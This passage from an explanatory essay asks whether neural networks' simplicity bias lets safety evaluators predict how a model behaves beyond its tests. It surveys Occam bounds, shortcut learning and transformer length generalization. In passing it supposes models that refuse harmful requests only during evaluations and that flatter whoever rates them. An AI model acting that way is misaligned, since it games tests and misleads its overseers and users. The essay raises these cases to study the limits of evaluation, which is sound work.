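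Their learner is theoretical, because nobody could run it on a network of useful size. The bound also gets looser as the large network gets wider, whereas Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent does better with width. So the theorem can explain why a network generalizes at all without help from the training method, but not the rest of the performance.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* separates the effect of the architecture from that of the training method, which makes the results easier to reconcile. In the task with two digits, chance would give 50% accuracy. Randomly found networks that fit 16 images reached about 83%, and well-tuned gradient descent reached about 96%. The architecture accounts for much of the improvement over chance, but the training method still removes over three-quarters of the remaining errors. Differences of that size matter to a safety evaluator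 because networks trained by two different methods might differ in whether they give a rare unsafe response. Evidence about the bias therefore applies to a particular combination of architecture, starting weights and training method.

### Networks with a different bias

Neural networks do not necessarily prefer simple functions. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) examined networks with random weights and various components, and traced much of the preference to ReLU and similar activation functions. Networks with ReLU favored simple functions whatever the size of their weights, while networks with some other activation functions could favor complex ones.

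In a second paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues had a program search for the best activation function for each task. ReLU was close to the best for classifying images, but functions that bias networks less toward simplicity did better on some other tasks, including those that use tables of data and some where the answer is a number rather than a category. Engineers may have settled on ReLU partly because they developed their methods on tasks that suit it.

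Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied larger models from the CLIP family, which OpenAI developed to match images with text. They used a ratio that compares how strongly a model responds to gradual changes across an image and to fine detail. A model is simpler by this measure if it responds relatively more to gradual changes. When they gradually smoothed the activation function in one version of CLIP, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an earlier measure, developed on small networks, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. A method that detects the bias in a small network can therefore miss differences in a large one.

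Chang and colleagues also found that the best strength of bias depended on the task. Among the models they tested, those with a stronger simplicity bias did better, after further training, on images that differed from their training data, but those with a weaker bias held up better against adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an image to cause a mistake. Both results are relevant to safety tests because a deployed model meets unfamiliar inputs and people who are trying to make it fail.

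### What this leaves unmeasured in large language models

The best evidence about large language models in these studies concerns the order in which they learn. Belrose and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models, using copies saved throughout training to see when each kind of token pattern appeared. The work on sensitivity also covers transformers, the architecture that language models use, but most of its experiments used much smaller ones.

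None of these studies estimates how probable a language model's overall behavior was among all the behaviors that would fit its training data. The counting method needs the same function to come up repeatedly, and a language model has too many possible inputs for that. Researchers could compare models on just 100 chosen prompts, as Mingard and colleagues compared networks on 100 images, but each of those experiments needed between ten thousand and a million training runs. No developer can afford to train a large language model that often.

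Results from networks with random starting weights may also not apply to safety training, which usually begins with a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. That earlier learning is why "refuse harmful requests" could be a short rule for the model. The functions it can easily reach also differ from those within reach of a random network, which would produce only gibberish. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* itself cautions that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds to the initial preference for simplicity.

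A more practical experiment would repeat only the safety training, starting each run from the same pretrained model with the examples in a different random order. If the resulting models behaved alike on inputs outside the training data, that would be evidence of a strong bias in safety training, the stage that matters most for safety tests.

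## Simple by what measure, and is there a proof that simpler functions generalize?

The experiments on small networks used several measures of simplicity, and these can conflict. The parity function, for example, is simple by description length but complex by sensitivity. An evaluator who wants to rank the functions that fit the test results by simplicity has to pick a measure first, and the choice can reverse the ranking.

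### The length of a rule depends on the language

Description length depends on the language of the description, so it isn't a neutral measure of simplicity. Suppose a language has basic terms for "green", "blue", "examined before t" and "if, otherwise", and each takes 10 bits. "Green" then takes 10 bits, and the definition of Goodman's "grue" (green if examined before t, otherwise blue) takes 40. If every extra bit halves a rule's weight, "all emeralds are green" gets 2^30, or about a billion, times the weight of "all emeralds are grue". But in a language whose basic color words are "grue" and "bleen", the lengths swap, and "all emeralds are grue" gets about a billion times the weight of "all emeralds are green".

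Kolmogorov complexity has a partial defense against this problem, called the invariance theorem. A general-purpose programming language A can run any program written in another language B with the help of an interpreter, which is a program that carries out B's instructions. Therefore, for any object x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of the shortest interpreter for B written in A. This constant does not depend on x. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that a translator between languages would typically take up kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to training datasets that can run to terabytes.

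That reply works well for measuring the complexity of a large dataset, but less well for short rules. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, whereas a change of ten bits determined whether the safe rule was probable in the earlier example of three rules that pass the same tests.

Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that it matters whether the languages or the string are chosen first. Once two languages are fixed, the complexity per symbol converges to the same value in both as strings get longer. But for any particular string, someone can choose two languages that make its complexity differ by as much as they like. Safety evaluators face this second problem because they have a few specific rules to compare and no agreed language to compare them in.

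The same difficulty affects Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every program and gives shorter ones exponentially more weight. No computer can carry it out, but in theory its predictions converge on any pattern a computer can generate. Until then, they depend heavily on the choice of programming language. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result by Leike and Hutter that any way of acting, in any environment, can be optimal by this method given a suitable language.

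### Few parameters can still fit anything

Counting a formula's adjustable numbers, or parameters, doesn't avoid the problem, because the count is a poor guide to flexibility. For example, one rule has a single parameter, α, and answers "yes" to a number x if sin(αx) is positive and "no" otherwise. For the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, setting α to 101π gives yes, no, yes. Setting it to 111π gives no, no, yes. The digits of α/π store the answers, so we can choose α to produce any pattern of answers to these three inputs. The same is true if the list continues with 0.0001, 0.00001 and so on.

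Learning theorists call this kind of flexibility capacity. One standard measure of it, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points for which a class of functions can produce every possible set of yes-or-no labels. It is 3 for straight lines that divide a plane in two. It is infinite for the sine rules, which Sterkenburg and colleagues use to show that the number of parameters does not track capacity. The sine rules have only one parameter, but specifying it can take many digits.

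### The classical theorem is about classes of functions

Classical learning theory proves that capacity is linked to generalization. If a class of functions has finite capacity, with enough training examples every function in the class will probably have about the same error rate on new examples as on the training examples. The lower the capacity, the fewer examples this takes. If the capacity is infinite, no such guarantee exists. The theorem assumes that training and new examples are drawn independently from the same source.

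The functions in the class don't have to be simple for the guarantee to hold. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in clock-like arithmetic with 19 numbers. There are 19 × 19 = 361 functions of the form ax + b, and also 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The theory gives both classes the same guarantee, and so provides no basis for choosing which to start with. The second class looks contrived, but if it contains the true function, a learner who uses it will do well, while one who uses straight lines will usually fail to fit even the training data.

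The guarantee doesn't cover deep networks, because the same network can fit either true or random labels. Training also doesn't confine the network to a small, low-capacity part of what the architecture can compute. If it did, the networks trained on random labels should have made many errors on their training data, and they made almost none. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual techniques for discouraging complex functions, and the networks still generalized almost as well on real images.

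Many researchers now explain generalization differently, saying that training picks a simple function from among the many that fit the data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this quietly changes what the word "simple" applies to. The classical theorem is about the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and they know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. In their view, researchers call a property such as smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity "simplicity", which makes the preference for it look like an application of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. That label doesn't justify the preference, though the preference may be real and useful.

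To fill the gap, Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the three answers mentioned earlier: that the world is simple, that people make their data simple, or that simplicity suits only some domains. The philosopher E. K. Chen (2025) takes the broadest view and proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that nobody can ultimately justify this principle, but argues that inquiry has to start from one like it. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the success of machine learning may be evidence for a simple world, but they want an explanation of that success. Chen's principle would also be little help to a safety evaluator, since the laws of physics could be simple even if the right response to a harmful request depends on many details.

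The idea that people make their data simple applies better to carefully prepared datasets than to internet text, which people mostly collect as they find it.

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) look for assumptions that hold in a single domain, images. In a photograph, brightness tends to change slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge, and this mixture appears at every scale. Few photographs show something halfway between a cat and a dog. Batterman and Woodward find it plausible that gradient descent prefers smooth functions, but they argue that this preference works only because images have a matching structure, so learning may fail on data without it.

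This local approach is the most useful of the three to an evaluator because people can check it, for example by measuring how brightness varies across a set of photographs. To apply the approach to safety, researchers would need similar evidence that safe behavior has a structure that matches the network's bias.

### A bound for individual functions

Wilson thinks that the theory already exists and that deep learning is less mysterious than its reputation. So do Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Both papers rely on a result often called the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

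true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

Here K is the length in bits of the learned function's description in some fixed code, m is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the chance that the sample is misleading enough for the bound to fail.

The proof starts with one function chosen in advance. The chance that its error rate on m random examples is more than t below its true error rate is at most e^(−2mt²). But training chooses the function after seeing the examples, so the bound has to hold for every function at once. The proof divides the permitted failure probability δ among all the functions, giving a function with a description of K bits the share δ × 2^−K. These shares add up to at most δ if no description is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to a function's share and solving for t gives the square root in the bound.

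Suppose a model compresses to 8 million bits, or one megabyte, and makes no errors on 100 million independent training examples. K ln 2 is then about 5.5 million. With δ at 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3, which is negligible. Dividing 5.5 million by 200 million gives 0.028, whose square root is about 0.17. The model's true error rate is therefore at most 17%, with 95% confidence. The calculation doesn't use the number of weights, so a huge network can get a good bound if its trained weights compress well.

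Researchers have calculated such bounds for real networks. Wilson cites one for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. With 95% confidence, the network's error rate is at most 16.6%, compared with 90% for random guessing. He adds that recent bounds can get tighter as models grow, because larger trained models often compress better.

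Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one preference for simplicity could work on very different kinds of data. They took tabular data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel for each feature, and trained an image network on them. Neighboring pixels were unrelated, so the network's design for photographs didn't help. The network still performed well, and the Occam bound was close to its actual error rate on new rows. This is good evidence that a bias toward compressible functions is useful well beyond the data an architecture was designed for, even if other biases suit tables better.

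The Occam bound is a theorem about individual functions, but it doesn't favor simplicity in any ordinary sense. It holds for every code, so a code based on "grue" gives the grue rule the same guarantee that an ordinary code gives the green rule. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge bounds of this kind, but note that they are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code. At most 2^K functions can have codewords of K bits, so a function with a short codeword is one of a small number that someone singled out before seeing the data. If such a function fits a great many examples, luck is an unlikely explanation. Low capacity helps in the classical theory for much the same reason.

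Strong evidence supports the remaining factual claim, that real data are compressible in ordinary programming languages. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes with a standard program. After they shuffled the data, the same program only reduced it to 837 megabytes. They also show that a network that predicts labels well can be used to compress them, so good predictions on a large enough dataset prove that its labels were compressible. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute these findings but ask "low complexity relative to what, and why".

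### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if the code is chosen independently of the training data. Otherwise, a developer could train any model, assign it a one-bit codeword afterwards, and get an excellent bound for a function that had only memorized its examples.

The bound also requires that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, which seriously limits its use for safety. If a model refuses harmful requests only when some cue is present, and every training example contains the cue, the bound correctly predicts good behavior on new requests with the cue but guarantees nothing about requests without it.

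Even where the bound applies, an evaluator can do better by testing the model on fresh inputs. The K in the formula accounts for choosing a function after seeing the examples. A safety evaluation on fresh inputs doesn't need that term, because the model is already fixed when the tests begin. As the first section showed, 3,000 random tests without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For the one-megabyte model, the Occam bound gives 17% after 100 million training examples, and a sharper version for models with no training errors, (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m, gives 5.5%. To reach 0.1% with the sharper version, the model would have to compress to about 18 kilobytes.

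Fresh tests remain informative even if developers use them to choose among many models. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone picks the best of 100 million candidate models by their scores on 20,000 fresh examples, there is a more than 99% probability that the chosen model's true error rate is within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples. The formula above gives an even smaller gap, 2.4 points. The gap stays small because it depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

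The Occam bound therefore adds little to safety testing. It applies only to inputs like the tested ones, where the tests already provide a stronger guarantee without relying on simplicity. An argument that simplicity justifies trust beyond the tests has to rest on evidence about which functions networks learn.

### Can the network supply the language?

One reply to the problem of language is that the network's architecture already determines which language to use. As the last section explained, an architecture with random weights computes some functions more often than others, and these probabilities define a code that gives likely functions short codewords. Goodman could invent the words "grue" and "bleen" at will, but the architecture fixes this code. It is surely the relevant code for predicting what networks do.

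This removes the arbitrariness but risks circularity, because any set of probabilities defines such a code. If "simple" means "short in the network's own code", then the claim that networks favor simple functions means only that they favor the functions they favor. A network that nearly always learned the grue rule would count as simplicity-biased too. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about Solomonoff induction. For any practical prediction method, someone could choose a programming language and a limit on computing time that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal, so calling it one explains nothing.

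To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need a measure of simplicity that they can calculate without using the network and that predicts what the network does. Lempel-Ziv complexity met both requirements in the experiments on small networks, where functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity turned up most often, as predicted. That prediction could have failed, and it does fail for networks with certain other activation functions.

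Goldblum and colleagues found something similar in GPT-3, a large language model OpenAI released in 2020. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it, which again is a measure that doesn't depend on the model. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of that formula, and larger versions of the model gave simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did.

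Sterkenburg accepts that the match between Lempel-Ziv complexity and the prior of small networks is interesting and may be significant. He objects only to treating it as an approximation to a universal simplicity. He sees the match as a starting point for asking which data this bias suits. Mingard and colleagues, who study the bias, likewise say that it helps only if the data are simple in a similar sense.

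The claim that networks favor simple functions is meaningful for truth tables and number sequences, where independent measures of simplicity exist, but much less so for the rules that matter to safety. To compare "refuse harmful requests" with "refuse when alarming words appear", an evaluator would need to know how long each rule is for the particular model, and neither data compression nor short arithmetic formulas can provide that.

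### How pretraining changes the code

The lengths also change during pretraining, when a language model learns from a vast amount of text before its safety training. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the effect of background knowledge with the text of *Hamlet*. A compressed file is shorter than the full text, and a command that downloads the play is shorter still. A reader who has memorized the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring the length of a description relative to everything the learner already has access to, which for a pretrained model can include its own weights.

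A network with random weights has no concept of harm. To compute the rule "refuse harmful requests", it would need a detector for threats, poisons, fraud and much else, built up from patterns of tokens, and describing that detector would take an enormous number of bits. After pretraining, much of the detector already exists. If the model has learned about a million concepts, 20 bits are enough to pick out any one of them, and the rule needs little more than those bits and an instruction to refuse. A list of alarming words was short to describe even before pretraining, so pretraining may remove much of its advantage in simplicity over the safe rule.

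However, pretraining also makes unsafe rules shorter. A model trained on text about exams, audits and AI evaluations has concepts for those, so it can represent "refuse harmful requests during an evaluation" with one more codeword than "refuse harmful requests". The safe rule is still shorter, but the gap may be only a few dozen bits. The gap would be larger in a random network, which would have to build a detector for evaluations from scratch.

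This account is mostly theory. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if Solomonoff induction has the same background information as another method, the other method can't predict much better unless its program contains extra information about the data. They don't measure how long any rule is for a real model. There is some experimental evidence that training on text changes the code. Goldblum and colleagues had copies of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, generate short sequences of two symbols. Copies with random weights favored repetitive sequences, and pretrained copies favored them more strongly. But repetition is a very basic kind of simplicity, and this result doesn't show which concepts became shorter to describe.

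The Occam bound can take pretraining into account. If the examples used in later training played no part in pretraining, the pretrained weights can belong to the fixed code, and K only has to cover the change that later training makes. A change that compresses to 80,000 bits gets the same 17% bound from one million examples that the one-megabyte model got from 100 million. Developers can measure the size of this change, so they could estimate the lengths that matter for safety by training copies of the same pretrained model to follow different rules and comparing how small a change each rule requires.

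## Can knowledge of the bias predict how a network extrapolates?

Knowing about the simplicity bias helps a safety evaluator only if they can use it to predict what a network will do on inputs unlike its training data. Researchers have tested such predictions on small tasks, where they control the data and know which rules would fit it. Some predictions were accurate, including predictions that a network would fail. These relied on measuring how simple a rule is for the network, which can differ greatly from how simple it looks to a person.

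### How much data it takes to dislodge a shortcut

A network trained on photographs of birds may learn to recognize water birds by the water behind them. This rule is a shortcut because it relies on a feature that only happens to accompany the right answer, so it fails on a duck in a field. A rule about the bird's body is more complex but works in both places. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) proposes a way to predict which rule a network will learn.

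They treat learning as data compression. Imagine sending someone the correct labels for N images that they already have. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever extra information they need to correct its predictions. Apart from a part that is the same for every rule, the average length of the message is

length of the rule in bits + N × excess bits per example

The excess is how many more bits per label the rule needs than the best possible predictions would. A label takes one bit to send if the rule gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, and none if the rule is certain and right. The hypothesis is that a trained network ends up with the rule that minimizes the total.

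Suppose the rule about the bird's body takes 1,000 more bits to state than the shortcut but saves 0.05 bits per photograph, which is roughly what a perfect rule saves over a shortcut that is right about 99.4% of the time. With 1,000 photographs, the body rule saves only 50 bits, so the shortcut gives the shorter message. The body rule gives the shorter message only when there are more than 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 photographs.

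If the shortcut were right on every training example, the saving would be zero, and no amount of similar data would favor the better rule. The model described earlier, which refuses when alarming words appear, is an example if every harmful request in its training contains such words.

More data can also make a network extrapolate worse. Suppose the pictures came from two photographers, one who usually photographed water birds on water and one who usually photographed them on land, and each camera left faint marks. A rule that identifies the photographer from the marks and interprets the background accordingly could predict the labels better than the bird's body does, because some birds are too blurred to identify. It would fail on pictures by a third photographer. If this rule takes 5,000 bits more than the rule about the body and saves another 0.01 bits per example, the simplicity bias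 favors it beyond 500,000 photographs. The rule about the body, which is the one people want, is then favored only between 20,000 and 500,000 photographs. Marty and colleagues call such a range a robustness window. Below it, the bias favors the shortcut, and above it, a complex rule that infers the environment and exploits it.

Safety training could have an upper threshold too. If some of the people who rate a model's answers reward flattery, a rule of inferring who is rating and answering to suit them would fit the ratings better than a rule of answering honestly. With enough such data, training would favor the flattering rule.

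### A test with colored digits

Marty and colleagues tested their account by training a network to classify small images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was at least 5. Each digit was red or green, and the image could have a watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels along its right edge. High digits were red and low digits green in one group of images, and the colors were reversed in the other. Each group had its own set of watermarks.

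In one experiment, three-quarters of the images belonged to the same group and there were no watermarks, so color alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while shape always gave it but was harder to learn. In another experiment, the groups were equal in size, which made color useless on its own. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels before coloring the digits, so shape was right only 85% of the time. A network that memorized all 100 watermarks could identify each image's group, and the group and color together always gave the correct label.

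The researchers measured how much a network relied on each clue by shuffling that clue alone among the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. In the first experiment, networks switched from color to shape as the number of training images grew. In the second, they relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermark with more. The researchers repeated this with noisier clues and with different numbers of watermarks. The predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976, and most predictions were also close to the observed sizes.

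The predictions required a length for each rule. To estimate it, the researchers trained the same kind of network on images in which only one clue was informative, then added up the extra prediction error on new images until the network had learned the clue. By this measure, a rule is short if the network learns it from few examples.

Using the network to measure simplicity comes close to the circular reasoning described in the last section. It isn't circular, because the researchers measured each clue alone and then predicted what would happen when the clues competed, and that prediction could have been wrong.

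The networks had only two hidden layers, partly because the measurement requires training a new network at many dataset sizes. The theory assumes that each rule uses separate features, so it predicts sudden switches between rules. Real networks switched gradually and used a mixture of features near the switch. In most real tasks, features overlap and each predicts the answer only partly, so there may be no single dominant rule to predict.

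### Which tasks transformers carry over to longer inputs

A second group of studies predicts whether a transformer trained on short inputs will answer correctly on longer ones. This is a clear case of extrapolation because the training data contains no long inputs and the correct answer is known at every length.

A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, using a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position can collect information from earlier positions that meet some condition. A loop with one step per token doesn't fit this design, because the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. RASP, a programming language designed by other researchers, permits only operations that a transformer can perform. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) restricted it further. For example, they removed most arithmetic on positions, such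 as finding the midpoint of the input, because a transformer is unlikely to learn a version that works at every length.

The paper's working model is that a transformer tends to learn the shortest program in this language that fits its training data. If that program is also correct for longer inputs, the transformer should be too.

For example, a short program can copy a list of letters that are all different by finding the letter it just wrote in the original list and writing the next one. If letters repeat, the same letter can be followed by different letters, so the program has to keep track of its position. Transformers that Zhou and colleagues trained to copy up to 40 different letters could copy 50 perfectly. When the lists contained only two letters, repeated many times, the transformers failed on lists longer than those in training. The other tasks followed the same pattern.

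| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Near-perfect at length 150 after training on lengths up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent item | Yes | Strong |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training on lengths up to 35 |
| Copy a list without repeats | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training on lengths up to 40 |
| Copy a list with repeats | No | Fails |
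| Parity (is the number of ones odd or even?) | No | No better than chance at five or more extra tokens |
| Ordinary addition | No | No better than chance at five or more extra tokens |

Earlier work had already found several of these successes and failures, so a theory might have been fitted to them. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the tasks and checked whether the results changed as predicted. For parity, they had the transformer write down the running answer after each 1 in the input, which replaced the loop with a series of single steps. They also labeled the positions with letters. Every transformer trained this way on lengths up to 40 was perfect at length 50. Finding the most frequent item was already easy. When they added written steps that look natural to a person but require a longer program, performance on that task got worse.

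Addition shows that the training data also matters. With labeled positions, a program can add numbers in the usual order, but it is long because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last column. In 381 + 619 = 1,000, the carry runs through every column. Random sums rarely have long carries, so a program that handles only short ones fits nearly all of them. Transformers trained on random sums failed when the carry was longer than any in training. They succeeded after the researchers made carries of every length equally common. The new sums were examples on which the shortcut failed, like the photographs of ducks in fields.

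Another of their experiments shows that a different measure of simplicity can give the wrong prediction. A transformer was trained to report whether 20 bits were all 1. The last five were always 1 in training, so a rule that checks only the first 15 fits the data equally well. An earlier theory measured simplicity by the degree of the polynomial that expresses a function, which makes the 15-bit rule simpler. In the transformer language, the simplest program is one line that searches for a zero anywhere, and ignoring five positions would make it more complicated. The transformer checked all 20 bits and got every new case right. The result does not hold for simpler networks without the transformer's search mechanism, so predicting the answer requires knowing both the architecture and the right measure of simplicity.

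### A proof, and what it leaves out

Zhou and colleagues did not fully define their language, which made it hard to prove that a task has no program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, used C-RASP, a stricter language based on counting. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), C-RASP has since become the standard tool for studying what transformers of this kind can do.

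Huang and colleagues proved a guarantee for an idealized learner. The learner sees the right output for every input up to half of some maximum length, then picks the simplest, or very nearly the simplest, transformer that reproduces all of those outputs. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers, the size of the weights and the numerical precision. The process repeats with a larger maximum each time. If the task has a C-RASP program, the learner eventually gets every input right up to the full maximum length.

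The proof works by elimination. If a program exists, the preference for simplicity keeps the learner within a finite set of algorithms. Each wrong algorithm in the set makes a mistake on some input of finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include that input, the learner drops the algorithm, and eventually only correct algorithms remain.

A safety evaluator would like this kind of guarantee, because it uses a simplicity bias to get from observed inputs to unobserved ones. But the theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs have to be. It also assumes that the learner sees every input up to a given length and finds one of the simplest transformers that fit, and training by gradient descent meets neither condition.

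Even so, the theory made accurate predictions about real transformers. Huang and colleagues took 17 sets of strings that a machine with a small fixed memory can recognize. They found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to strings of 101 to 150 symbols on the 13 sets and failed on the four. In one of the four, the strings contain the letters a, b and e, and the task depends on whether the last letter other than e is a b, which a person can see at a glance. The older LSTM networks did well on all 17 sets, so these failures come from what is simple for a transformer.

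*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides whether any such set of strings has a C-RASP program. To test it, they trained transformers on 125 sets, again using strings up to length 50, and measured accuracy on strings up to length 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on the sets with a program and collapsed on the others, usually soon after length 50.

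Two of the sets look almost identical. One contains strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and the other contains strings built from "ab" and "aabb". Only the first has a program. In that set, the number of a's so far minus the number of b's rises above zero during "ab" and falls below zero during "bbaa", so counting is enough to check the blocks. In the second set, the difference rises above zero in both blocks. When it is 1, the program would need to determine whether it had already reached 2 in the current block, which can't be done from counts over the whole string. Few people would guess from the patterns alone that a transformer can extend the first set but not the second.

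These experiments somewhat favored success. Yang and colleagues chose the training settings that did best on the longest strings, and their main results show the best of several successful training runs. The theory therefore predicts what a transformer can learn under good conditions better than what a single training run will produce, which is what an evaluator usually has to judge.

Researchers also disagree about how much the existence of a short program implies about what a network will learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) accepts that a small transformer might find such a program by chance, but argues that a large one starts as a chaotic mixture of many computations and may not find it easily.

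One apparent counterexample supports that caution. Parity has no C-RASP program, but parity for strings with at most 50 a's does, because the program can list the acceptable counts (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50). Transformers still fail to extend it to longer strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the size of the program. The list grows in proportion to the limit on a's, whereas a program that checks for more than 50 a's needs only the number 50, which takes six binary digits. The paper proves, for two restricted versions of C-RASP, that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the size of the program. That bound is enormous for bounded parity and modest for the 50-a check, which transformers do extend almost perfectly.

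The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that bounded parity needs that much data. For C-RASP as a whole, no algorithm can calculate how long the training inputs must be. But as in the experiments with colored digits, the complexity of a rule mattered, not just whether the network could represent it.

### Pretraining changes the predictions

Most of these transformers started from random weights, but *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) tested the theory on pretrained language models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The models had to copy strings, or find a given letter in a string and report its neighbor. They were consistently better at reporting the neighbor on the right than the one on the left, although the two are equally easy according to the theory. The difference probably arose because predicting the next word in ordinary text gives a model constant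 practice at looking up what came after something. Further training on the task removed the difference in the cases where the theory guarantees generalization.

The models also copied strings with repeats almost perfectly at lengths up to 50, although the theory classifies this task as hard. They did poorly at finding the neighbor of a letter's first occurrence, which the theory classifies as easy. The researchers then asked the models to copy meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Errors usually began at a token that was followed by different tokens in different parts of the paragraph, which is where the theory predicts difficulty.

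Pretraining therefore changed which tasks were easy without removing the underlying limits. An evaluator who used the costs of rules for a new transformer to predict a language model's behavior would get some predictions right and others wrong. (Whether anyone can predict a language model's failures in one domain from another is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### Newton's law is not the simplest rule for every network

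Planetary motion looks like an ideal case for a simplicity bias. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. This short formula accounts for every orbit in a simulated solar system. Given enough data, one might expect a network biased toward short explanations to find it.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of the next position explained more than 99.99% of the variation. The researchers then gave it small amounts of further training on new tasks whose answers depended on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. If the transformer had organized its knowledge around these quantities, it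 should have treated two orbits alike when the quantities were alike, but it often did not.

They also trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and three didn't include distance. The formulas only summarize erratic predictions, so the transformer may not have computed any of them. But when they trained a comparison model directly on the masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

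An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict the next move and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had kept the information needed to identify legal moves and lost other details of the board.

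Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure with planets. One problem was how the earlier transformer received positions. The earlier researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the transformer had to learn from the data which intervals were close together. It learned only an imprecise map of space, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

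The transformer still did not learn Newton's law until the researchers also changed its context length, the number of past positions it could use. With a context of two positions, they could read the gravitational force from inside the trained network almost exactly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match). With a context of 100, they could read the dimensions and orientation of the planet's ellipse almost exactly (about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). The network with the long context had learned something like the approach of Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

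Each method suits the information available. Over a short time step, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Gravity determines the acceleration, so two past positions and the force are enough to predict the next position. A transformer with 100 past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. On the kind of orbit it was trained to predict, this method was more accurate than applying Newton's law because it is less sensitive to noise, so training did not favor a switch to Newton's law.

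The two rules would predict different motion if something new happened, such as a passing star pulling the planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but their experiments did not test this. Their method also shows only that a quantity is present inside the network, not that the network uses it. Still, the same type of network, trained on the same orbits, represented different laws depending on a setting that has nothing to do with physics. A rule that is simple for a physicist need not be simple for the network, and an evaluator who predicted Newtonian behavior because Newton's formula is short would have been wrong about most of these networks.

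### What the successful predictions had in common

In every case where the predictions worked, researchers had listed the candidate rules beforehand and could measure how difficult each would be for the network. Marty and colleagues added the clues to the images and measured how quickly a network learned each one. For the tasks with longer inputs, people already knew the correct algorithm and could write it as a program or prove that no such program exists. Liu and colleagues knew both Newton's and Kepler's descriptions and could search for each.

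Developers could try something similar with safety rules by training copies of one pretrained model to follow different rules, as described earlier. The number of examples each copy needed would be another estimate of how complex its rule is for the model. Developers could combine this estimate with how well each rule fits the real safety training to predict which rule the model has learned, then check the prediction with new tests.

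The harder requirement is a complete list of the rules the network might learn, because comparing their simplicity can only rank the rules on the list. Someone who had listed only Newton's law and Kepler's ellipses could have measured how simple each was for the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained and still mispredicted its behavior, since it seems to have followed neither. For a language model, the candidates include every way of telling acceptable requests from unacceptable ones that agrees with the training data, and nobody has a complete list of those.

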